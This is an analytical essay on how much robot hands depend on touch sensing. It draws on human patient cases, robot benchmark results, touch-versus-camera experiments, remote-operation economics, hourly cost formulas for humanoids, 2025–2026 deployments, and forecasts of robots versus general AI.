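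The numbness therefore slowed her, but she could still do the task. She had the most trouble before striking the match, when she had to separate one thin match from the others and turn it between her fingers. The demonstration covers only one person doing one task, and it understates what people lose without any touch at all, because she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. But she had no time to practise with numb fingers, whereas a robot trained without touch gets hundreds of practice runs.

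Ian Waterman lost touch and proprioception below the neck after an illness at the age of 19, although his muscles still worked and he could still feel pain and temperature. At first he could not control his limbs at all. Over many months he learned to move by watching his body and thinking about each movement, and he eventually walked, wrote and held an office job. He still has to concentrate on movements that other people make automatically, and he falls if the lights go out.

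Other patients do worse with their hands. In the early 1980s, neurologists in London studied a man who had lost most of the feeling in his hands but little of his strength. He could move his fingers one at a time and trace shapes in the air with his eyes closed, yet he could not write with a pen, fasten his shirt buttons or hold a cup in one hand. He could not keep a steady force for more than a second or two unless he watched.

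Robots rarely have that problem. Their encoders report the joint angles, and their motors can hold a constant torque as long as they don't overheat. A robot without touch sensors is more like the woman with numb fingertips, or someone who uses a split-hook prosthesis.

A split hook is a pair of curved metal fingers at the end of an artificial arm. In the most common design, the wearer opens it by moving a shoulder, which pulls a cable, and rubber bands close it. The metal has no feeling, but the wearer can sense the pull of the cable and some pressure and vibration where the socket meets the arm. People use these hooks for farm work, repairs and cooking. In 2016 a man with a body-powered gripper beat rivals with motorized hands in the arm-prosthesis race at the Cybathlon, a Swiss competition built around everyday tasks. The result reflects his skill more than the device, but it shows that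 a single opening and closing movement, with very little feeling, is enough for a wide range of work.

The rubber bands also do part of the job that touch does in a natural hand. They fix the pinching force, so the wearer does not have to judge it. The wearer adds bands to hold heavier things.

These cases show that a hand without touch can do useful work, usually slowly and with more attention. But in all of them, a human brain with years of experience of how objects behave controls the hand, so they don't show whether a robot's policy can learn to do the same work.

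### Household tasks with cameras alone

In September 2025, Holson, a colleague of Brooks, published the best-known test, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. It set robots fifteen household tasks, with bronze, silver and gold medals in each of five events. He chose tasks beyond what robots could then do. In his view, robots learned from a person who operated them by remote control, with no force feedback at the wrist, no sense of touch, little control of individual fingers and limited precision. Robots can fold towels within those limits because a camera can show whether the grip is good, and an error of a centimetre hardly matters. Holson expected tasks such as using a key or spreading peanut butter to need something new.

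To win a medal, a robot had to work by itself in an uncut video at normal speed, and it could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken. The woman with numb fingertips would easily have met that time limit.

In December 2025, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* presented robots that opened and went through a self-closing door, turned a sock inside out, used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan. The company, which develops AI models for robots, adapted its existing model to each task, usually with less than nine hours of new data. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that the robots completed 11 of the 15 tasks. That count appears to include peeling an orange, which the robot did with a metal tool, against the rules. The robot also picked the key up from a table, although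 Holson had asked for a bunch of keys to be dropped into its hand.

These robots had simple pincer grippers and no force sensing. Holson told Scientific American that cameras on the wrists, close to the fingers, let the robot judge force by sight. The rubber on the fingers bends when the gripper squeezes something, and the bread sinks under the knife when the robot presses too hard. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reproduces a remark in which Holson says he was wrong to think that spreading and wiping needed force feedback and that keys and socks needed many-fingered hands.

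This is strong evidence that such tasks don't require touch, but much weaker evidence that robots can do them reliably enough for practical work. The policies succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. At that rate, a robot would complete a chore made up of five such tasks about 4% of the time, assuming each task's outcome is independent. Holson also warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might cause the robot to fail, and that each step toward handling such variety seems to take about ten times as much data.

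The results do not settle the argument about Figure and Tesla either. Physical Intelligence trained its model on robot data, including demonstrations in which a person operated the robot, so the recordings, unlike videos of human hands, contained movements that the robot's own gripper could make. Without prior training on robot data, a standard model completed none of the tasks. Figure has since added touch, and it credits touch sensors and cameras in the palms for some of the dexterity of Helix 02, the control system it announced in early 2026.

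Physical Intelligence's robot failed two gold-medal tasks for reasons unrelated to touch. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool.

Holson then set fifteen harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, including catching a thrown egg, separating a yolk, hammering a nail, putting a cover on a duvet, sorting a hand of playing cards and turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it. He describes current robots as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". Four tasks from the first round also remained open: a self-closing push door, the dress shirt, the orange without a tool and the original version of the key task. As of August 2026, Holson had listed no winners for the new tasks.

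Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reports that humanoids broke records in sprints and other sports but struggled with practical jobs such as hammering nails. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, considers a humanoid making a cup of tea in someone's own kitchen to be science fiction still. Hammering requires speed and a strong grip as well as touch, so failures like this don't show that touch is what the robots lack.

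### The same robot with and without touch

A cleaner way to measure the value of touch is to train policies with and without touch input on the same demonstrations and test them on the same robot.

In a large recent comparison, *Which Physical Tactile Cues Matter for Contact-Rich Imitation Learning?*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 720 trials with a gel sensor on one finger of a gripper. In *SimpleTouch*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) added touch to π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) covers five tasks, and its scores appear to give partial credit. *ContactDP* (2026) separates the effect of force sensing from that of touch. In *TacZero* (2026), a general-purpose AI model called Astra inserted a peg with no training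 on the task.

| Experiment | Tasks | Trials per condition | Cameras only | With touch or force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Turning and inserting a test tube, wiping a board, inserting a peg | 90 | 57.8% | 78.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Mahjong, wiping a board, picking up chips, inserting a USB plug | 80 | 37.5% | 71.3% |
| *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* | Five, including turning a page and screwing in a light bulb | 50 | 26% | 70% |
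| *ContactDP* | Electrical connectors in three sizes | — | 40–70% | 87–93% with force, 96–100% with force and touch |
| *TacZero* | Inserting a cylindrical peg | 20 | 50% | 75% |

The differences in the first two rows are too large to be due to chance, but the one in the last row could be. Yang and colleagues changed the sensor and also gave their version of π0.5 an extra network for touch, so part of its gain may come from the model's design.

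The benefit of touch varied a lot from task to task. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, touch raised successes from 14 to 23 out of 30 with the test tube, but only from 20 to 23 with the peg. The robot had to turn the tube inside its gripper, where the fingers can hide the movement. Inserting a peg is a standard demonstration of touch, but the robot could already do it fairly well using cameras. Hard tasks also remained hard with touch. Yang and colleagues' robot inserted a USB plug in 6 of 20 attempts with touch and 2 of 20 without.

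For the connectors in *ContactDP*, most of the improvement came from force sensing and a smaller amount from touch sensing at the fingers. This matters for cost and durability because a force sensor can sit away from the fingertip, where nothing scrapes it. *TA-VLA* (2025) describes a robot arm that detected from its joint torques that it had failed to plug in an electric car charger, then succeeded on its second attempt.

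A robot may need touch sensors only during training. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes policies that were trained with touch data but then ran on cameras alone. On four real tasks, they succeeded 72.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a policy that had never used touch. The touch data probably taught them which small visual changes indicate contact. A company could then put delicate touch sensors on a few training robots and leave them off the thousands it deploys, which would avoid most of the wear.

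The researchers repeated the test with the camera images at half brightness, using 20 trials per task. The policy that had never used touch averaged about 39%, the one that had used it only in training averaged 66%, and one that used it throughout averaged 74%. Using touch only in training therefore gave most of the benefit of using it throughout.

In *Visible Touch* (2026), a robot that failed to grasp an object usually tried again, with or without touch sensors, because the cameras showed that the gripper was empty. The exception was a transparent tube, where the cameras missed the failure and the policy without touch ran out of time instead of trying again.

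A common weakness of these experiments is that most were run by people who were developing a new sensor or method and who chose the tasks. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContactBench 1.0*, had less reason to favour touch, since they were building a benchmark of 36 everyday tasks for other laboratories to use. They compared two existing camera-only policies with two related policies that used touch, on six of the tasks, and found that touch made no meaningful difference. The camera-only policies did struggle to detect and react to contact, however. Xiang and colleagues suspect that touch did not help because the sensors covered too little of the gripper and the policies did not learn to turn touch readings into the right movements.

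Their result concerns particular policies on particular tasks, so it does not contradict the others. But it suggests that a company should not count on gaining 20 or 30 percentage points by adding touch sensors to an existing policy.

### Whether touch lacks a front end and an archive

Brooks is right that engineers helped speech, image and language networks learn, but they now help less. Many newer image models divide a picture into plain square patches and learn almost everything else, without the built-in pattern detectors that Brooks describes. Methods from this work can also be used with gel sensors, because their output is already an image.

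Qin and colleagues tested how much engineered processing adds. Policies that received the raw image from the gel succeeded in 66 of 90 trials. When the researchers also gave the policy separate calculations of the contact's shape and the gel's sideways stretching, the number rose to 71, a difference that could easily be chance. Changing how the policy combined sight with touch raised it to 77.

Yang and colleagues' results are kinder to Brooks. They tested several policies on six simulated tasks, with 100 attempts at each task.

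| Policy | Use of touch | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 46.3% |
| Tactile-VLA | Feeds touch into the vision-language network | 41.8% |
| FTP-π0.5 | Has a touch input but no earlier training on touch | 45.2% |
| FTP-1 | Same design, first trained on a large collection of touch data | 66.7% |
| SimpleTouch | Uses a ready-made network that already interprets touch | 77.5% |

Connecting a touch sensor to the policy did not by itself improve performance. Performance improved when the system included a network that had already learned to interpret touch signals, which is roughly what Brooks means by a front end. Other researchers had trained that network on several kinds of sensor and many tasks, and Yang and colleagues then needed only 50 demonstrations of each new task. The missing front end therefore looks like something researchers can train from data within a few years, without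 the century of groundwork that telephones provided for speech.

Little touch data has been recorded so far, but robots may not need as much of it as there is video on the internet. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling* kept the number of robot demonstrations fixed and added recordings of people doing the tasks, with touch data. Average success at turning a page, screwing in a light bulb and flipping a switch rose as follows.

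| Human recordings | Average success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 250 | 8% |
| 500 | 29% |
| 750 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 84% |

At half a minute each, a thousand recordings would take a little over eight hours. Making a thousand recordings for each of a thousand jobs would take about 8,300 hours, or four people working for a year, which a well-funded company can afford. This estimate assumes that every job needs as much data as these three and that a policy trained in one place works in another. The second assumption is doubtful.

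The extra recordings also contained more examples of movement, so touch may not explain all of the improvement. *ViTacWorld* (2026) helps separate the two effects. It used a learned simulator to generate extra practice runs that included artificial touch signals, then trained π0.5 policies on them with and without touch. After two rounds, average success on four real tasks rose by 36.5 percentage points with touch and by 34.5 without it. The policy with touch was better on every task at every stage, but nearly all of the improvement came from more practice.

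### Why companies rarely hire remote operators

Ted Sanders, a forecaster who doubts that transformative AI will arrive by 2043, infers from the labour market that robot bodies are inadequate for ordinary manual work. A robot controlled remotely by a person has the benefit of human intelligence, so weak software can't be the reason it fails. Wages in many countries are a small fraction of those in rich ones, so if robot bodies were good enough, companies should be hiring people in low-wage countries to operate robots in high-wage ones, but they rarely do.

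The inference carries weight because a person controls the robot, which rules out AI as the cause of failure. But a remote worker depends on a network connection and controls as well as the robot's body, and any of the three can make the arrangement fail.

Controlling a robot from far away adds delay. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal takes at least 60 milliseconds to travel 12,000 km and another 60 to come back. Processing the video adds more. In those 120 milliseconds, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre that keeps pushing into a wall at 0.2 metres per second builds up another 240 newtons of force. The operator of a stiff robot therefore has to move it very slowly near anything solid. Sending force back to the operator's hand helps over short distances, but with a long delay it can make the arm oscillate, because the operator reacts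 to a force that has already changed.

The controls are often the worst part of operating a robot remotely. Holson recalls working in 2008 on a robot that had a hand with 22 independent movements on one arm and a large two-finger gripper on the other. The hand was so hard to control that he used the gripper for most remotely operated tasks. A better hand helps little if the operator can only tell it to open and close. Holson also points out that there is no good standard way to convey force to the operator, who therefore can feel no more than the woman with the match could with her numb hands.

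Slowness alone can cancel the savings from hiring remote operators at lower wages. If a remote operator earns a quarter of the local wage but takes four times as long, the labour costs the same, and the company still has to pay for the robot and for someone nearby to help when it drops something or breaks down.

Surgery shows that people can do very delicate work by remote control with little touch when most of these obstacles are absent. Surgeons have used the da Vinci robot to cut and stitch tissue inside patients for more than two decades. Until 2024 its instruments gave them no force feedback, so they judged force by watching the tissue stretch. The surgeon usually sits in the same room, so the delay is negligible. The controls follow the surgeon's hands closely, the instruments suit the job, and an operation is valuable enough to justify the cost.

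Physical Intelligence's tasks provide more direct evidence about ordinary robots. The company's policies learn from demonstrations, so people must have operated the same simple grippers to use keys, spread peanut butter and turn socks inside out. The grippers were therefore adequate for those tasks, at least at a slow pace, but the gripper was the obstacle for the shirt sleeve.

Some companies employ remote operators in a supporting role. A customer that uses Physical Intelligence models to pack orders says the newest version has raised its success rate and made work less tiring for its remote intervention team, which steps in when a robot needs help. One person who only handles failures can look after several robots, which costs less than having one operator per robot. As autonomy improves, full-time remote operators may disappear before they become common, even if robot bodies are good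 enough.

The scarcity of remote operators is therefore good evidence that today's robots, controls and connections together cannot compete with a worker on site, but only weak evidence that the robot's body is the cause. A better test would compare the speed and error rate of skilled operators in the next room, using good controls and force feedback, with those of people doing the same job by hand.

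### Where touch matters most

Touch is most valuable when the important part of the task is hidden and a wrong guess has serious consequences, as when inserting something out of sight. Xiang and colleagues' benchmark includes a charger whose body hides its pins, and they mention screws whose tips disappear behind the nut. The benchmark also varies things a camera can't show in advance, such as how tightly a socket grips the plug and whether a doorknob opens at 45° or 60°. A person keeps pushing or turning until the resistance changes. A robot with only cameras has to judge success by how the parts look, and a plug a millimetre short of fully inserted looks much like one that is all the way in.

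Pressing steadily on a surface poses a similar problem. In *A2I-VLA* (2026), a π0.5 policy with no force input failed to wipe all the writing off a blackboard because it had no way to detect whether the eraser was pressing hard enough. A model with force and touch inputs averaged 95% over three tasks including this one, compared with 70% for π0.5, but the two models also differ in other ways.

Cables are hard to handle because they change shape whenever the robot moves them. To find the end of a tangled cable, a person often lets it run between finger and thumb, gripping just tightly enough not to lose it. Two fingers that each press with a force G drag on the sliding cable with a force of 2μG, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.5, a 2-newton grip pulls with 2 newtons, while a 20-newton grip pulls with 20 and may yank the far end out of its socket. Cameras can follow a thick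 cable across an empty table, but inside a machine or a car door, the fingers hide the section they are holding and other components hide the rest, so a robot probably needs to feel whether the cable is sliding, stuck or out of its grip.

Robots fold towels and T-shirts well without touch, but separating two layers of cloth is much harder. A cotton shirt is only a fraction of a millimetre thick, and a camera cannot easily show whether the gripper has caught one layer or two. People do this by rubbing the layers between their fingers and feeling them slide. Physical Intelligence's robot has opened a thin plastic bag by sight, a task the company calls extremely hard. Buttoning is also hard to do by sight, because the fingers cover the buttonhole as the button goes through it.

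Fragile objects need touch less often than one might expect, because the force that breaks an object can be much greater than the force needed to hold it. A 60-gram egg weighs about 0.6 newtons, so with a coefficient of friction of 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 0.6 newtons. The shell can withstand roughly 30 newtons between flat, padded surfaces. A gripper that always squeezes with 3 newtons, as a spring or rubber band could ensure, would hold nearly any egg safely without sensing anything.

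Catching a thrown egg without breaking it depends mainly on moving the hand back with the egg. At 3 metres per second, the egg carries 0.27 joules of energy. Stopping it within 1 cm takes an average force of 27 newtons, which is about enough to break it, while stopping it over 10 cm takes only 2.7 newtons.

Gripping without touch is difficult when the robot does not know what it is about to pick up. A one-litre carton of milk weighs about 10 newtons and, with the same friction, needs a 10-newton grip, which would flatten a raspberry. Camera images are usually enough to distinguish milk from raspberries, but they don't show whether a carton is full or empty, or whether condensation has made the cardboard slippery. A robot that packs mixed groceries without touch has to choose its grip force from appearance alone, and it can detect that the grip is too light only when the carton starts to fall.

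## What an hour of robot work costs

A robot that works slowly and drops things can still be worth using if its work is cheap enough. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated how cheap a robot body would have to be for AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than $25 an hour. They allowed $15 an hour for computing and $10 for the body. If the body lasts 20,000 hours, it can cost up to

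$10 × 20,000 = $200,000

They based their estimate of a robot's lifetime on other machines. Long-haul trucks last about 12,000 hours, tractors 4,000 to 10,000, and computer-controlled milling machines about 30,000. They warned that versatile robots might wear out sooner because the technology will be less mature.

One estimate of how many robots the world would need starts with a tenth of the world's workers, 500 million people, who work about a trillion hours a year. If 80% of that work is physical, robots would have to supply 800 billion hours a year. If each robot lasts 20,000 hours, factories would have to replace 40 million worn-out robots a year. If a robot lasts only 5,000 hours, the number rises to 160 million.

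### Prices and shipments

Several humanoids now cost far less than $200,000. The Robot Report gives a launch price of $16,000 for Unitree's G1, and 1X lists NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month for customers who can wait longer. Unitree's R1 cost $5,900 in 2025 (Demaitre, *Unitree designs R1 humanoid robot to be agile and affordable*, 2025). Better hands raise the price, and MIT received a quote of $60,000 for a research version of the G1 with force-controlled hands.

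Digit 5, the newest version of Agility's warehouse humanoid, is at the top of the range, with a planned price of about $200,000 (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). The average humanoid sold for about $29,600 in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026).

| Robot | Price | Hours it must last to cost $10 an hour |
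|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 | $5,900 | 590 |
| Unitree G1, basic version | $16,000 | 1,600 |
| 1X NEO | $20,000 | 2,000 |
| Average humanoid, first half of 2026 | $29,600 | 2,960 |
| Unitree G1, research version with hands | $60,000 | 6,000 |
| Agility Digit 5 | $200,000 | 20,000 |

On purchase price alone, the G1 and NEO easily meet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's condition. NEO has to last only 2,000 hours to do so, a year of full-time work. Prices may fall further, since SemiAnalysis estimates that Unitree makes a 67% gross margin on the G1 even at $27,300 before tax.

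But the condition also requires a body that can do most manual jobs. The G1 is about as tall as an eight-year-old, and SemiAnalysis says Unitree's humanoids have a reputation for being useful only for entertainment and research. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes NEO as slow and still in need of help, with a battery that lasts four hours.

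Production is much further from the target than price. IDC counts about 18,500 humanoids shipped in 2025 and close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026. That is a pace of about 50,000 a year, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's scenario needs 40 million a year, 800 times as many. IDC expects more than 750,000 a year by 2030, which is only 2% of what the scenario needs. About 30% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026, or about 7,500, went into real-world work, up from about 16% in 2025. Most of the others went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres.

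### A fuller formula

To compare a robot with a worker, a buyer needs to know what it costs the robot to get through as much work as a person does in an hour:

C = (P/L + M + E + sw) / v

P is the robot's price and L is its working life in hours. M is the hourly cost of maintenance, and E is the hourly cost of energy and computing. A person earning a wage of w supervises the robot for a share s of the time, so s is 0.1 if one person supervises ten robots. v is the robot's speed relative to a person's.

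As an illustration, suppose a $20,000 robot lasts 5,000 hours and costs $1 an hour for maintenance and $1 for energy and computing. It needs supervision 10% of the time at $25 an hour, and works at 0.4 times a person's speed. Then

C = (4 + 1 + 1 + 2.5) / 0.4 = $21.25

| Change to the example | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $21.25 |
| Supervision halved | $18.13 |
| Price halved | $16.25 |
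| Robot free of charge | $11.25 |
| Speed doubled | $10.63 |
| Working life halved | $31.25 |
| Full-time remote operator at $25 an hour | $77.50 |

Halving the robot's price saves $5, while doubling its speed saves about $10.60, slightly more than a free robot would save. Doubling the speed spreads every other cost over twice as much work. The example may overstate the benefit a little, since a faster robot can run into problems more often. If the robot needs help with the same share of items at any speed, doubling the speed doubles the supervision per hour, and the saving falls to $7.50.

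Slowness also multiplies the cost of computing. The example includes $1 for energy and computing because a policy trained for one job needs far less computing than the human-level AI in the 2023 estimate. If computing cost $15 an hour, the same robot's work would cost more than $56 an hour.

A robot with a low purchase price can still cost a lot per hour if it wears out quickly. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elon Musk said the robot's hands, durability and AI were unfinished, and that Tesla has to make sure Optimus does not wear out after a month of use. A $20,000 robot that ran day and night for a month and then failed would cost $28 an hour in hardware alone. If it worked at 0.4 times a person's speed, the hardware would cost $69 for the work a person does in an hour.

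Idle time also raises the hourly cost. If a household uses NEO for an hour a day and replaces it after five years, the robot works 1,825 hours and its hardware costs $11 an hour.

### How poor touch raises the cost

Poor touch makes a robot slower. The woman with numb fingertips took about four times as long to light a match. If the robot in the example worked at 0.25 times a person's speed instead of 0.4, its work would cost $34 an hour.

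It also leads to breakage. Suppose a person handles 250 items an hour, so the robot handles 100. If items are worth $10 each and the robot ruins one in 500, it destroys $2 of goods an hour. That adds $5 to the cost of a human-equivalent hour, as much as halving the robot's price would save.

Supervision is usually the largest cost of poor touch. The next table assumes that the robot attempts 100 items an hour and a person needs one minute to fix each failure. The other costs are the same as in the example.

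| Success rate | Share of time supervised | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.7% | $16.04 |
| 94% | 10% | $21.25 |
| 90% | 17% | $25.42 |
| 79% | 35% | $36.88 |
| 58% | 70% | $58.75 |

The last two rows use the average success rates that Qin and colleagues measured with and without touch. At those rates, touch would save about $22 an hour, more than the robot's purchase price adds to the hourly cost. The robot would still be more expensive than a worker who costs $25 an hour.

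If a robot wears out two $100 touch-sensing fingertips every 200 hours, replacing them costs $1 an hour, or $2.50 per human-equivalent hour. If the fingertips raised its success rate from 90% to 94%, they would save more than they cost. For a robot that already succeeds 99% of the time, even perfect touch would save only about $1 in supervision, which helps explain why robots that carry boxes seldom have touch sensors.

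### The cost of working near people

Safety rules add cost through fences, stoppages and slower movement. Agility's Digits have worked in caged or separate zones, according to New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*. A fence is a one-time expense, but the robot has to stop whenever someone enters its zone. If it stands still for 10% of the shift, the cost per hour of work in the example rises from $21.25 to $23.61.

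Without a fence, the robot has to keep the force of any collision low. Peak force is proportional to speed. A robot arm with a 100:1 gearbox that hits an object with 297 newtons at 0.5 metres per second would have to slow to 0.24 metres per second to stay below, say, 140 newtons. The same arm with a spring behind the gearbox could keep moving at 0.5. If arm movements take up half the robot's working time, slowing down raises the cost of the same work from $21.25 to about $33. A compliant arm can save about $12 an hour where people are nearby.

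A walking robot can hurt people by falling on them, even if its arms are soft. A 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 550 joules, more than 600 times the energy in that arm collision. Cutting the power stops a fixed robot arm safely but makes a walking robot fall over. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking humanoid.

Agility designed Digit 5 to work beside people without a cage, according to Koetsier's *Agility’s First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More* (2026). Other companies avoid the problem by using robots without legs. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) describes General Motors' experiments with robots that have arms and hands but do not walk.

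### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

The deployment with the longest record is at the logistics company GXO, which has rented Agility's Digit robots for its warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, since June 2024. GXO confirms that the robots have moved more than 100,000 totes, which are plastic boxes for carrying goods. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility lists three robots there, but neither company has published the robots' working hours or speed.

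A total of 100,000 totes over the 28 months to October 2026 averages about 165 per working day. A person moving one every 30 seconds would finish that in less than an hour and a half. The robots have done little work, though they may have worked short hours rather than slowly.

| Deployment | Robots | Task | Result | Who supplied the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GXO, Georgia | 3 | Moving totes | Over 100,000 totes | Customer and maker |
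| Schaeffler, United States | 3 or 8 | Moving totes | About 25,000 totes, 98% accuracy | Maker |
| BMW, South Carolina | — | Loading sheet-metal parts | Over 90,000 parts in 11 months | Customer and maker |
| PIABOT G2, China | — | Seat-belt components | 2,283 tasks in 8 hours, no errors | Trial report |
| AGIBOT, Shanghai | 6 | Running a convenience store | 1,730 tasks in 24 hours | Trial report |

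Customers and robot makers don't always give the same count of robots in use. Schaeffler, which makes machine parts, has said that three Digits work in its American plants, while Agility, Digit's maker, lists eight in its slides.

At a BMW plant, robots from Figure helped build more than 30,000 cars. Figure gives their running time as about 1,250 hours, which works out at roughly 70 parts an hour. Ulrich Wieland, a logistics executive at BMW, said of the humanoids at the same plant in August 2026 that "they're still slower than humans", according to Carscoops.

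In the Chinese trials, performance depended heavily on the setting. The G2's 2,283 tasks took an average of 12.6 seconds each, so it must have worked almost without a pause. In the shop, the six AGIBOT robots averaged one task every five minutes. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) reports that only four finished the shift. One could not get past a full rubbish bin and walked out of the store, and another could not stock shelves.

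Few companies report how often a person has to step in, although the cost formula depends heavily on it. Agility's 98% accuracy would mean two errors per hundred totes, but the figure doesn't include how long each one takes to fix. Durability records are also short. Crowe reports that Digits have logged more than 65,000 hours in total at nine customer sites. That is only three or four times the 20,000 hours that Live in the Future gives as Agility's target life for a single robot.

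If a Digit does last 20,000 hours, or two shifts a day for five years, its hourly cost is already close to a worker's. Buying one costs $400,000 over five years, including installation, software and maintenance, or $20 an hour. Renting costs $535,000, or $26.75 an hour. On a single shift, both hourly figures double. Dynamo's *Agility Robotics humanoid* puts Agility's own costs at about $150,000 for parts, $15,000 for installation and $15,000 a year for servicing, which comes to $12 an hour over 20,000 hours, so Agility has some room to lower its prices.

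According to Koetsier's *GXO Doubles Down On Humanoids* (2026), GXO has run more than 45 humanoid pilots, but its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, says they have not yet produced a clear return. He expects one in a couple of years. In Brady's *GXO CEO* (2026), Kelleher says that better hands are a major focus of the pilots and that some humanoids in GXO's operations can now sort lipsticks.

GXO's largest plan is with the robot maker Apptronik. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that trials in working warehouses will begin in 2027, and that the companies intend to deploy up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years if the robots meet productivity and safety targets. 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026) reports that Apollo has reached 96% of the human baseline in tests of warehouse jobs such as kitting (gathering items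 that belong together). It does not report how long the tests lasted or how much humans helped.

Amazon's Vulcan, the best-known warehouse robot with a sense of touch, is an arm that pushes items into crowded fabric bins and takes them out. Its sense of touch comes from force sensors in its tool, which measure how hard it is pushing, rather than from a sensitive skin. Amazon said in 2025 that Vulcan could handle about 75% of the items Amazon stocks at speeds comparable to a person's, and that the robot had stowed more than 500,000 items. Vulcan passes items it cannot handle to people and works mainly on the highest and lowest shelves, which are awkward for workers to reach.

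Vulcan shows that force sensing can survive real warehouse work and that a robot doesn't need to handle every item to be useful. But Amazon is both Vulcan's maker and its customer, and it has not published the robot's hourly cost.

### Brooks's forecast

In September 2025, Brooks predicted that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. The evidence so far is consistent with this. Agility's robots move totes, which takes little dexterity, and the company had an operating loss of $140 million on sales of $1.8 million in 2025. Unitree earns good margins, but mostly from robots that do no manual work for their owners. Vulcan handles varied goods, but it is not a humanoid.

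Humanoids also have to compete with simpler machines. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, says they can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". The research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoids in full production use in factories and supply chains through 2028.

Brooks's ten-year forecast still looks too long for at least one narrow job. A Digit that costs $20 an hour and needs a $25-an-hour supervisor 10% of the time would cost $22.50 an hour in total. At 90% of human speed, it would match a $25-an-hour worker on cost for the same output. If Apollo can do kitting in a working warehouse nearly as fast as it reportedly did in tests, at a similar price, the forecast could prove wrong by about 2030. Kitting varied goods should count as minimal dexterity, though Brooks could reasonably reject a job with only a few familiar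 items.

Household work gives Brooks more support. Figure says its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed only 9%. Even with that improvement, an owner would still have to finish or redo nearly half of the chores.

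## Whether cheap capable robots or general AI arrives first

If general AI arrives first, people will keep doing most manual work for a time, perhaps directed by software. If cheap capable robots arrive first, they will take over manual jobs one by one, as narrower software learns each job. Forecasters disagree about the order, partly because they define the same terms differently.

### What counts as general AI

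A common definition of general AI covers essentially all the work a person can do remotely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their 2023 forecast for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, so they used the contest's stricter definition, under which AI must do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Such tasks include cleaning hotel rooms, so AI cannot qualify until robots can do that cheaply.

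"Capable robot" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a body that works well when a skilled person controls it or a machine that does the work by itself.

| | If general AI means all remote work | If general AI means nearly all work at human cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robot body works well under a skilled operator | Either could come first | The body has to come first |
| Robot does most manual jobs cheaply by itself | Either could come first | The robots come first, or both arrive together |

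The remote-work definition covers more physical work than it seems to. People already fly drones and perform surgery remotely, so an AI that can do every remote job can do these too. It should also be able to control a robot about as well as a human operator can, though quick, delicate handling may need a separate, faster policy. If such an AI still can't get a robot to do a job, the limitation is probably the robot's body.

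The blog Second Thoughts examines the claim that highly capable robots will follow within a few years of AI that can handle most knowledge work. Such AI would probably speed up the development of robot software and possibly hardware, and investors would spend heavily once the goal looked close. The blog acknowledges that this reasoning is loose. It adds that more than a quarter of US GDP comes from industries that rely heavily on physical labour, so a long wait for capable robots would delay automation in a large part of the economy.

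### How good the robots have to be

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split their forecast into ten steps. They gave each step a probability of success by 2043, assuming the earlier steps succeed. The last row of the table combines five of the steps.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find algorithms for general AI | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Computing for a person's work costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
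| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation, AI-related delays, war, pandemics and depressions do not push the date past 2043 | 38% |

The probabilities multiply to 0.4%. If good, cheap robots were certain, the figure would rise only to 0.7%. The cost of computing lowers it far more than uncertainty about robots does.

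In the forum thread about the paper, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that the robot step has no clear meaning, because how good the robots must be depends on how good the AI is. He wrote that very powerful AI could use existing bodies, while weak AI would need bodies far better than a person's.

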